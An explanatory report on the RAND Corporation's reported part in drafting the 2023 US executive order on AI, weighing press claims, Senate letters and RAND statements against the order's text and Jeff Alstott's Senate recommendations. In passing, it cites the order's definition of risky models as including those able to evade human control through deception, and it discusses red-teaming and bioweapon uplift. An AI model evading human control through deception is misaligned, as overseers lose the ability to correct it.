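# RAND's role in shaping the 2023 US executive order on AI

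## What were the 2023 AI executive order, RAND and Open Philanthropy?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main instrument of policy on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it just under fifteen months later, on the first day of his second term. Among other things, the order required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. In December 2023, press reports said that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works mostly for US government agencies, had helped to draft the order. RAND had taken large gifts from Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and the reports raised the question of whether a private donor's priorities had influenced a presidential order.

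### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the officials who run federal departments. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service (the research arm of Congress), that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress has delegated it by statute. For example, a president can tell the Secretary of Commerce, who works for the president, to write guidelines on testing AI models, but generally needs a statute to make a private company hand over information.

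The text of Biden's order contains other limits. Agencies could carry it out only within existing law and with money Congress had appropriated, and nobody could sue the government for failing to follow it. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so for them the order uses "is encouraged to" instead of "shall".

Executive orders usually follow a procedure that dates from an order John F. Kennedy issued in 1962. An official writes a first draft because the president asked for one or because an agency wants a policy that it cannot impose on other agencies alone. The Office of Management and Budget circulates the draft, and interested agencies commonly comment on it in three or more rounds. Justice Department lawyers then check that the order is lawful, and the White House staff secretary takes it to the president with a note of any remaining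 disagreements. Every participant Richards names in this process belongs to the executive branch. Presidents have skipped this procedure for important orders without legal consequence.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a rule that federal contractors must tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed the rule, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Trump revoked Biden's AI order as part of a list of revocations, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Revoking an order does not undo the work agencies have already done under it, so Trump issued a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025), telling officials to review everything done under Biden's.

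### What the order covered

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. They sorted the actions into eight areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

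Much of the order had little to do with the largest models. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development had to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems that might break fair housing law. The Secretary of Labor had 180 days to publish principles for employers on job losses and on the data they collect about their workers. To promote competition, Biden urged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its rulemaking powers, and told the Commerce Department to include start-ups and small firms when it spent the semiconductor subsidies Congress had approved in 2022. The order also contained many visa measures to bring AI researchers to the United States. Federal agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and adopt minimum safeguards wherever their use of AI affected people's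 rights or safety. The order discouraged them from banning generative AI outright.

Section 4, on safety and security, is the part that matters most for the RAND story, and it was not a small part. It takes up about eight and a half pages, roughly a quarter of the document, and Harris and Jaikaran list 27 requirements under it. These include:

- guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured tests that try to make a model fail or behave dangerously;
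- risk assessments for power grids and other critical infrastructure;
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to keep dangerous sequences away from would-be attackers;
- methods for labelling AI-generated images and text;
- a public consultation on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run;
- a separate memorandum on AI in national security.

Section 4.2 of the order required AI developers to report to the government, and the core provisions of that requirement fit on less than one page. The full order also covered housing, visas and federal hiring, so a claim that somebody helped to draft "the order" could refer to anything from that page to the whole document.

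### The reporting duties and the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), that is useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. In practice, a model counted if the computing power used to train it exceeded a set amount, called a compute threshold,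 until the Commerce Department developed a better test.

Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack; who owned and held the finished model's weights and how the company protected them; and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Under Section 4.2, a company that filed its reports could train and release any model without a licence.

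Biden imposed these duties on private firms under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reporting duties to Title VII, which contains the Act's powers to gather information. These are milder than the Act's best-known powers, in Title I, which let a president make companies fill government contracts first and direct where scarce goods go. Officials used Title I powers to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

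The main provision there, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports from any person, inspect records and take sworn testimony where "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act. Congress added in 2003 that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before using it, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Companies can ask for their submissions to be kept confidential, and officials may then publish them only if the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

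Republicans called this use of the Act overreach, although Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, regards it as far more modest than an order compelling production. The complaint has some arguable basis in the statute. The power to demand reports exists to serve the Act's purposes, and it is unusual to use a defence production law to require continuing reports on whether a commercial model might help someone build a biological weapon. The administration justified the reports in the opening words of Section 4.2, which tie them to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. On that reading, AI is part of the industrial base, and the government has to know whether it can depend on it.

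Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies. The companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines and make sure that foreign resellers checked their buyers' identities. Biden based this part of the section on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

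The Defense Production Act also lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026. In October 2026, after that date had passed, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the Trump administration planned to use the Act to raise fuel production.

### RAND

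RAND, short for "research and development", began as a military contract. According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND at the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1946 to keep the civilian scientists and engineers who had worked on the war. Their first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship", now called a satellite, in three weeks. RAND left Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit. Its researchers later built one of the first mainframe computers with stored memory and, from 1950, studied the Soviet leadership.

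Much of RAND's government work runs through four federally funded research and development centers, which are research bodies that outside organisations run for US agencies under long-term contracts. According to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*, a page on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Marketplace website, such centers exist to meet special long-term needs that neither the government nor other private organisations could meet as effectively. Three of RAND's four serve the military: Project AIR FORCE, the Army's Arroyo Center, and the National Defense Research Institute. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the institute's sponsors as including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the defence intelligence agencies. The fourth, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, works for the Department of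 Homeland Security. All four produce studies and analysis on questions such as how to buy equipment faster or where future risks lie.

RAND has had many other clients. RAND (2013) told Congress that it had done research for departments from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs, as well as for the National Institutes of Health, two Federal Reserve banks and the intelligence community. Private donors have traditionally supplied a small share of the budget. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* puts revenue in 2014 at $270 million, with about half from the Pentagon, most of the rest from other agencies and roughly 10 percent from philanthropy. Those figures are old, but they show that before the AI gifts, RAND was a private organisation that ordinarily advised officials and got most of its money from government.

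### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. It grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff choose causes based on how much is at stake, how little attention a problem already gets and how much difference extra money would make. These criteria have led them to fund malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and work on AI.

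The case for funding work on AI rests on the same three questions. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution had, perhaps within decades. They saw a risk of catastrophe if people misused very capable systems or developers lost control of them. When they took up the subject in the mid-2010s, few other funders supported work on it. Given those premises, even a modest chance of reducing the danger would justify large grants, including grants for research on government policy. People who find the danger speculative, or who think that discrimination and other present harms deserve the money more, tend to see such grants as backing for one side of an argument.

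Much of this reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can with their money or careers. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers at Oxford, and much of its early effort went into comparing charities that work on global poverty. Some members prioritize catastrophic risks, including those from AI, because they think preventing such a disaster would do more good than almost anything else. Many others work on poverty or animals and have no involvement with AI, and the movement has no central authority. Open Philanthropy has long been its largest funder, but the two are distinct, and a person can take money from Open Philanthropy without belonging to the movement.

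### Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott

Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. His official RAND biography, *Jason Matheny* (March 2023), lists a doctorate in applied economics and early posts at institutions including Oxford University, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity. He later directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Immediately before joining RAND, he led White House policy on technology and national security under Biden, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

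Jeff Alstott had worked at the same institutions in less senior roles. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Alstott (2023) describes working as a program manager at IARPA, where his portfolio included AI, biosecurity and forecasting. He also worked at the White House as director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and as an assistant director at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he dealt with competition in technology and its risks. By September 2023 he was a senior information scientist at RAND. Both men therefore joined RAND with inside knowledge of two White House offices that handle technology policy, and their interest in AI and biosecurity dated back to their earlier government jobs.

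### Timeline

Harris and Jaikaran calculated the deadlines below from the order. Agencies did not always finish the work on those dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Matheny becomes president and chief executive of RAND |
| 19 September 2023 | Alstott testifies to a Senate subcommittee on AI and biosecurity |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| December 2023 | Press reports say that RAND staff helped to draft the order |
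| 28 January 2024 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters |
| 26 July 2024 | Deadline for red-teaming guidelines and for a report on open-weight models |
| September 2024 | A Senate letter takes up the press reports about RAND |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order |

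## What is the evidence that RAND staff helped draft the order?

RAND has confirmed that its researchers contributed to Executive Order 14110. People still dispute what they contributed, and nearly everything published on that point is based on a single Politico article from mid-December 2023, about seven weeks after Biden signed the order. Two documents repeat the article's claims. One is a story that the technology news site VentureBeat ran within days, by a reporter who had just interviewed RAND researchers about AI security. The other is a letter of 13 September 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), in which Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in the order.

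### Politico's claims at second hand

The most serious claim is that RAND staff drafted text for the order. In the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Cruz cited Politico as reporting that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, on safety and security. Cruz did not name the scientist, but the VentureBeat reporter, summarising the same article, used that title for Jeff Alstott.

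Cruz put quotation marks around only the word "substantial", so a reader of the letter cannot tell whether "written drafts" is Politico's phrase or Cruz's paraphrase of something looser. The wording matters because a page of suggestions and a finished clause are both written, but only the clause could have gone into the order unchanged. Neither Cruz nor the VentureBeat reporter identifies the person who told Politico about the drafts, or indicates whether that person had seen them. The reporter's summary is also milder than Cruz's, describing RAND researchers as "key policy influencers" behind the order's requirements without mentioning drafts.

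Cruz also told Matheny that he had "openly admitted", days before the signing, that RAND assisted the White House in drafting the order. His footnote cites Politico, so the committee did not establish this itself. Neither summary of the article gives Matheny's words, names his audience or refers to a recording or transcript. If Matheny did make the remark then, it is better evidence than anything RAND said later, because it came before the press controversy gave RAND a reason to choose its words carefully. It would also describe work that was finished or nearly so, since Biden and his aides met to finalise the order on Thursday 26 October, four days before the signing (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). Matheny may still have overstated RAND's role, as chief executives tend to talk up their organisation's influence. "Assisted in drafting" could also cover anything from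 a telephone call to a complete section.

Cruz was a hostile reader, and parts of his letter are unreliable. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a sitting member of the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, although VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023. These errors don't show that Cruz misreported Politico on the drafts, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on his paraphrase.

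Later articles repeat the claim but add no new witnesses. According to an editor's note on The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, the story "has been updated to correct that the RAND Corporation drafted" the order. The note could mean that the earlier version wrongly credited RAND with the drafting, or that the new version now does so. Either way, one version of the story changed "helped to draft" to "drafted", and counting each retelling as a separate source would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

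### RAND's statements from 2023 to 2026

RAND's first known response to the story was in the Politico article. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, a spokesperson described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Cruz presented this as an attempt to play the work down. The description was still a considerable concession, because recommending provisions means advising on what the order should contain.

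Sella Nevo gave the next account, also in December 2023. He directed the Meselson Center, a small RAND group that works on biological threats and emerging technologies. He told VentureBeat that neither he nor his center "were directly involved nor were we aware of the EO". He said their work had not affected the order's security rules but might have indirectly influenced other parts, which he did not specify. If by "security" he meant the protection of AI systems, one candidate is the order's provision on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which was among the subjects the center was then studying.

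The reporter had reason to ask Nevo, who had just published a report with four co-authors, including Matheny and Alstott, on how AI companies can keep attackers from stealing their model weights. The order required companies to tell the government how they protected those weights. Nevo answered that the provision was already part of the voluntary commitments the White House had secured from AI companies months before his report came out. His answer gives good reason to doubt that the report was the source of the provision, but it does not rule out that Matheny or Alstott had passed on similar ideas earlier by some other route.

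Nevo also objected to the tone of the Politico article, which he found conspiratorial. He said RAND had given research and analysis to policymakers for decades, adding, "It is literally what we do." This defends RAND's general practice but does not establish what its staff did in this case.

Besides Politico, Cruz cited one other source for his sentence about the drafts, a question-and-answer piece that RAND published in March 2024 after five of its researchers held a panel discussion. This citation is probably not evidence that RAND confirmed the drafts. Neither RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a newsletter summary of the discussion, nor The Debrief's longer account, *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, mentions the order. The most likely explanation for the footnote is that Cruz's staff wanted a source for Alstott's job title, which also appears in The Debrief's account.

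In the discussion, Alstott said that a lack of knowledge had historically kept attackers from making biological weapons, and that AI could close that gap. The same worry underlies part of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. According to The Debrief, Alstott and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux thought AI threatened humanity's future, while their colleagues Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not regard it as an irreversible threat at present. If Alstott's concerns reached the order, they reflected the views of only one group at RAND.

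A RAND spokesperson gave the fullest statement in September 2025, in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda*. The spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that policymakers had asked RAND for help with it and its researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis". RAND did not make clear in its other statements who initiated the contact.

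Fox News paired the denial with a 2017 speech that Matheny gave to an effective altruism audience while he was working in government at IARPA. He said that even fairly junior officials can have great influence, and that contractors and think tank experts can influence the government from outside. The speech shows that Matheny had thought about this kind of influence six years before the order, but it is not evidence of who wrote any part of the text.

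By July 2026 RAND was describing its influence in much larger terms than "initial recommendations". In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo called a RAND center known as CAST "pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy", though he was not speaking of the order in particular. The difference may reflect the audience, since organisations often describe the same kind of work more modestly when critics ask about it than when they are presenting themselves.

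### Whether the statements are consistent

RAND's statements concern different people, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Nevo spoke for the Meselson Center, and told VentureBeat that it was among the smallest of RAND's dozens of centers. Alstott ran a different one, the Center for Technology and Security Policy. The 2025 "no role" statement was only about Matheny. These statements could all be true if Alstott and a few colleagues did RAND's work on the order.

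The 2025 denial is also compatible with the admission that Cruz attributes to Matheny, because a chief executive can report what his staff have done without having done any of it himself. If "crafting" in the denial means writing and editing, Matheny could still have approved the work or put his researchers in touch with former White House colleagues. The denial rules out both if the word covers any contribution at all.

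Nevo's claim that he was unaware of the order is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. He ran a RAND center and had written a report with both Matheny and Alstott, so he would probably have heard if Matheny described RAND's help openly to RAND staff in the last week of October. He may have meant only that his center did not know of the order while it was doing the relevant research. It is unclear whether the two accounts contradict each other, because we don't know where Matheny spoke.

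The two spokespersons' descriptions show a clearer shift. "Initial recommendations for some provisions" implies that RAND staff proposed things the order should do. "Technical expertise and analysis", given on request, suggests a more passive service, such as explaining how developers measure the computing power behind a model. Both can be accurate, since an official may ask an expert what to recommend. But the later wording is more comfortable for RAND, and it appeared after Cruz's letter and a change of president, when involvement in Biden's order had become a liability in Washington.

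None of these statements, as Cruz and the two news outlets report them, contains a denial that RAND researchers wrote draft language. A spokesperson who knew they had written none could easily have said so in response to Politico's most damaging claim. But lawyers and press officers often avoid specific denials for other reasons, so the omission is only weak evidence that the researchers wrote draft language.

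### How White House officials described the drafting

Officials gave their own accounts in the week of the signing, six weeks before the Politico article. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by what he had seen of AI. Biden had looked at fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The two reporters trace the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content to those demonstrations. The drafting followed months of meetings. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, as did the Cabinet, and Biden questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several more. Labour and civil rights organisations also pressed the White House, and the American Civil Liberties Union met with officials. The final Oval Office session was scheduled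 for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

This is good evidence that Biden took an interest in the order and that many outsiders were heard, but it reveals little about Section 4.2. Biden's alarm about voice cloning does not explain the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes a minimum number of parameters, and neither Reed nor the other officials said who wrote it.

People in Washington use the word "draft" loosely, as another account from that week shows. In *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), aides to both men described Barack Obama's contribution. He met AI company leaders and pressed them on national security and bias, spoke to academics, advocates and congressional leaders, and discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June. Nobody in the article describes him writing any of the order. When a headline credits somebody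 with helping to draft a presidential document, it may mean only that the person gave advice that officials valued. The claim about RAND is more specific, if Cruz relayed it correctly, because it includes written drafts.

Landers and Barr also reported that the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security had taken the lead on national security recommendations. RAND already worked for Homeland Security, so officials there could have routinely asked its researchers questions. Nobody has said this happened. The "policymakers" in RAND's 2025 statement could have worked at Homeland Security, another agency or the White House.

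RAND does not appear in either of these accounts from the week of the signing. This is only weak evidence against its involvement, because officials promoting a new policy had much more reason to mention a former president than a think tank's technical staff.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, was better placed than most to know where the order's technical language came from. His host at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, introduced him as a leader of many of the administration's AI initiatives from the chief of staff's office (CSIS, 2024). Records behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny recruited Buchanan from Georgetown University to work on AI policy while Matheny was at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022. RAND's president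 therefore knew Buchanan well, and the two could easily have contacted each other, but the records do not show that they did so about the order. Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", which describes whom he reported to but not whose suggestions he read.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, from late 2025, Buchanan mostly discusses an earlier policy, the limits on exports of advanced chips to China, but he also explains how ideas became policy in the Biden White House. He and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI, as he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* the year before. He said that working out the theory was often the easy part. It took until 2022 to get the export controls through the interagency process, in which departments argue over a proposal before it reaches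 the president. If the AI order went the same way, many officials would have had the power to change an outsider's draft, and some of them already knew the subject.

### Four degrees of involvement

"Helped to draft" can mean that an outsider supplied an idea, answered technical questions, wrote draft text, or decided what went into the order. These roles involve very different amounts of power, and the evidence for each also differs greatly.

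The best-supported claim is that RAND researchers answered technical questions. A RAND spokesperson confirmed this to Fox News, and no official or RAND employee has publicly denied it.

RAND also put forward ideas, since "initial recommendations" can hardly mean anything else, but officials may not have needed RAND for them. The White House had obtained commitments on protecting model weights months earlier, and Buchanan had been making the case for computing power since 2020. Cruz pointed out that the order matches the recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony of September 2023. Officials may have borrowed from Alstott, he may have known what they were planning, or they may all have been reading the same research and talking to the same people.

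RAND staff probably wrote some draft text, but nobody has documented it. Politico reported that they did, Matheny had apparently spoken of helping with the drafting, and RAND did not clearly deny it when it had the chance. But the sources are few, the wording is secondhand, and people use "draft" loosely. How much RAND staff wrote is also unknown, and it would be a poor guide to the importance of their work. The core reporting duties in Section 4.2 are so short that a researcher who wrote two paragraphs of them could have affected AI companies more than someone who wrote ten pages on federal hiring.

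No evidence suggests that anyone at RAND decided what the order would contain. In every account by an official, Biden and his staff made that decision. These accounts call for some caution because the officials wanted to show a president in command, but Politico's claims, as Cruz and VentureBeat relay them, do not contradict them on this point. Someone without the power to decide can still influence the result by writing the first draft, because reviewers with little time tend to amend the text in front of them, and a definition that nobody objects to may remain in the final order.

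### The records that nobody has published

As of December 2026, nobody has published the drafts that RAND staff reportedly sent, their emails with officials, or a list of their meetings. Cruz asked RAND for a list of meetings, among other things, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024). The records the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act concern Buchanan's hiring more than a year before the order.

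The missing drafts would let a reader compare RAND's wording with the signed text and see what officials kept, changed or threw out. The missing emails would show whether officials approached RAND first, as its spokesperson said in 2025, and whether they asked for facts or for wording. A list of meetings would show how early the contact began and whether Matheny attended. For now, Alstott's Senate testimony is the closest public substitute for the drafts.

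## How closely does the order follow what RAND staff had proposed?

Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects on which Jeff Alstott advised the Senate in September 2023. It fully adopts only one of the duties he proposed, which is to report large computing clusters. Where Alstott wanted other legal requirements, the order mostly has companies describe what they are doing or officials write guidance. Other people had proposed most of these ideas before he testified, sometimes in wording much closer to the order's than his was.

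Alstott testified on 19 September, six weeks before the signing, to a subcommittee chaired by Senator Maggie Hassan. His testimony is only a rough guide to what RAND staff may have sent the White House. He presented the recommendations as his own views, not RAND's. He was also addressing Congress, which can give an agency new powers over private companies, something a president generally cannot do. Anyone at RAND who drafted text for the White House would have had to work within that limit, so the drafts may have been closer to the final order than the testimony is.

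### The six recommendations

Alstott's first three recommendations call for government oversight of each stage of building a large AI model: the hardware, the training and the release. A developer assembles thousands of advanced chips, spends millions of dollars on a training run, and then either offers the model through a website or publishes it in full, after which nobody can recall it. The fourth recommendation would help companies and agencies share information about safety problems. The last two concern gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order. Alstott expected that attackers would be able to learn from AI how to design a pathogen and, as synthesis became cheaper, to make one.

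| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters report them to the government, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | 4.2(a)(ii) required reports; 4.2(c) and (d) told the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers; no clause required security at clusters | Reporting adopted, customer checks narrowed, security left out |
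| 2. Developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) protect them from theft and leaks | 4.2(a)(i)(A) and (B) required developers to report their protections | Weakened to disclosure |
| 3. Independent assessors review frontier models before and during training and before release, with a power to hold back unsafe ones | 4.2(a)(i)(C) required developers to report red-team results; 4.4(a)(i) asked for recommendations on regulation | Weakened, and the power to hold back left out |
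| 4. A safe harbor lets companies and agencies share safety and security problems | No provision in Section 4 | Left out |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | 4.4(b) ordered a voluntary framework that included customer screening, and tied federal research money to it | Weakened |
| 6. Sellers screen synthesized DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework covered screening but set no length | Weakened |

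### Clusters and cloud customers

The order included the cluster-reporting requirement that Alstott had asked for. Section 4.2 applied it to companies, other organisations and individuals that owned clusters, whether or not they were training a model. Alstott had suggested measuring clusters by the number of chips, and the order used computing speed instead, but the purpose was the same.

He had also asked for adequate cybersecurity at these clusters, but the order did not require it. A company developing a large model had to describe how it protected its training runs, while one that rented out the machines had to report only the cluster itself.

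Alstott proposed customer checks for anyone running a very large computation. The order's checks covered only foreigners and could not bind anyone until the Commerce Department turned them into regulations. They went further than Alstott's in one respect, because foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify every foreign account holder, including those who never trained a model.

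Both differences probably come from the law behind the provision. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, takes its definitions of cloud services from Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Trump's order dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud companies. Biden extended that policy to the training of large models, so this part of the overlap with Alstott's list had a Republican precedent, which Cruz did not mention.

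### Security and testing of frontier models

Alstott wanted the government to require developers to "maintain responsible security procedures" during and after training. Section 4.2 required them to report their protections but set no minimum standard, so a company with poor security could have complied by describing it truthfully. Compulsory disclosure can still change behaviour, since few companies would want to report their own weaknesses to officials, but it is a weaker tool than a legal standard. Section 4.1 came closest to setting a standard. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure development, but nothing in that section obliged developers to follow it.

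The order differs most from what RAND staff had proposed on independent assessment. Alstott compared his proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Assessors would study the risks before training began, test the model at intervals during training and review it again before release. If they found the model unsafe, the government could hold it back until the developer fixed the problem. At the hearing, he spoke of giving a model "a green light or a red light", according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

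Section 4.2 required companies to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from NIST. Until NIST had written that guidance, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers. On a plain reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The section did not provide for an independent assessor, a schedule of tests or a way to stop a company from proceeding.

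Two other clauses partly match Alstott's proposal. Section 4.1 told the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. Those tools could have helped officials check what companies told them, but no clause required developers to hand over a model for testing. The order left open whether the government should control releases, but Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might pose such risks.

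Limits on presidential power may explain this gap better than disagreement over policy. Alstott told the senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system that was predictably going to kill millions of people. He suggested giving that authority to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy, or to a new independent agency, and left the choice to Congress. Biden's information-gathering powers under the Defense Production Act did not let him block a product, so White House officials could have favored holding back dangerous models and still left that out of the order.

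### The missing safe harbor

Section 4 has no counterpart to Alstott's fourth recommendation, a safe harbor that would let companies and agencies tell one another about safety and security problems in their systems and work on solutions together. A safe harbor usually protects people who follow its rules from legal liability. Without one, for example, competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law, and a company that admits to a flaw may worry about lawsuits.

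The reports that Section 4.2 required went to the government, not to other developers, and came with no new protection of this kind. The closest provision created a board at the Department of Homeland Security, with members from companies, universities and government, to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, including how to respond to incidents. The board might have helped its members share what they knew, but it would not have protected anyone who did so.

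### Gene synthesis

The order covers gene synthesis in more detail than Alstott did, but with less legal force than he wanted. The danger is that someone who cannot obtain a deadly virus might order its DNA in pieces and assemble them. Alstott wanted sellers to know who their customers were and to check each fragment above a certain length for signs that it came from a pathogen or could be used to make one.

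Section 4.4 required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a framework for screening both orders and purchasers. Officials had to keep identifying genetic sequences that could threaten national security, choose standard screening methods, and set up a process for reporting suspicious activity. NIST was to work with the industry on technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening and report on it every year.

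The framework could only "encourage" suppliers to screen. But federal agencies that fund life-science research had to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. This would give suppliers that wanted to sell to federally funded laboratories a strong reason to comply, but a supplier could still sell unscreened DNA to everyone else. The order probably took this approach because Biden could attach a condition to research money more easily than he could regulate an industry by decree.

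The order omits some of the details Alstott proposed, including a minimum length for screening. He also wanted customer checks to cover cloud laboratories and benchtop synthesizers (small machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA), but the order names neither. Its reference to "manufacturers" alongside providers may have been meant to include the makers of these machines.

Biden's order is also more cautious than Alstott about how much AI adds to the danger. Alstott wrote in his testimony that existing models could already help nonstate actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When Hassan asked about the risk, he said researchers were still working out its size. RAND had not yet finished an experiment comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. Section 4.4 of the order leaves the question open and directs Homeland Security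 to evaluate the threat and the Pentagon to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

### Testing the "all six" claim

In the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations. In a footnote, he tells readers to compare the hearing with the order, but he cites no particular clause. The claim is false because the order does not capture the safe harbor recommendation. It captures the other five only in the sense that it deals with the same subjects. Biden imposed what Alstott had asked for in only one part of one recommendation.

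A more careful claim, that five subjects from a short list appear in one section of the order, would still sound impressive, but other people's lists might have matched just as well. One way to check is to compare the order with the testimony of the two witnesses who appeared with Alstott that afternoon.

One of them was Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. His written testimony, *Advanced Technology* (2023), recommends licences for the most advanced models and know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. At the hearing he added that DNA synthesis companies would need to recognise dangerous sequences that were on no existing list, because AI could help to design new pathogens. He also suggested that the government require makers of deepfake software to leave traces in their output that technical analysis could detect. Section 4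 of the order covers customer checks, DNA screening and the labelling of synthetic content, all in a milder form than Allen proposed, and leaves out licences.

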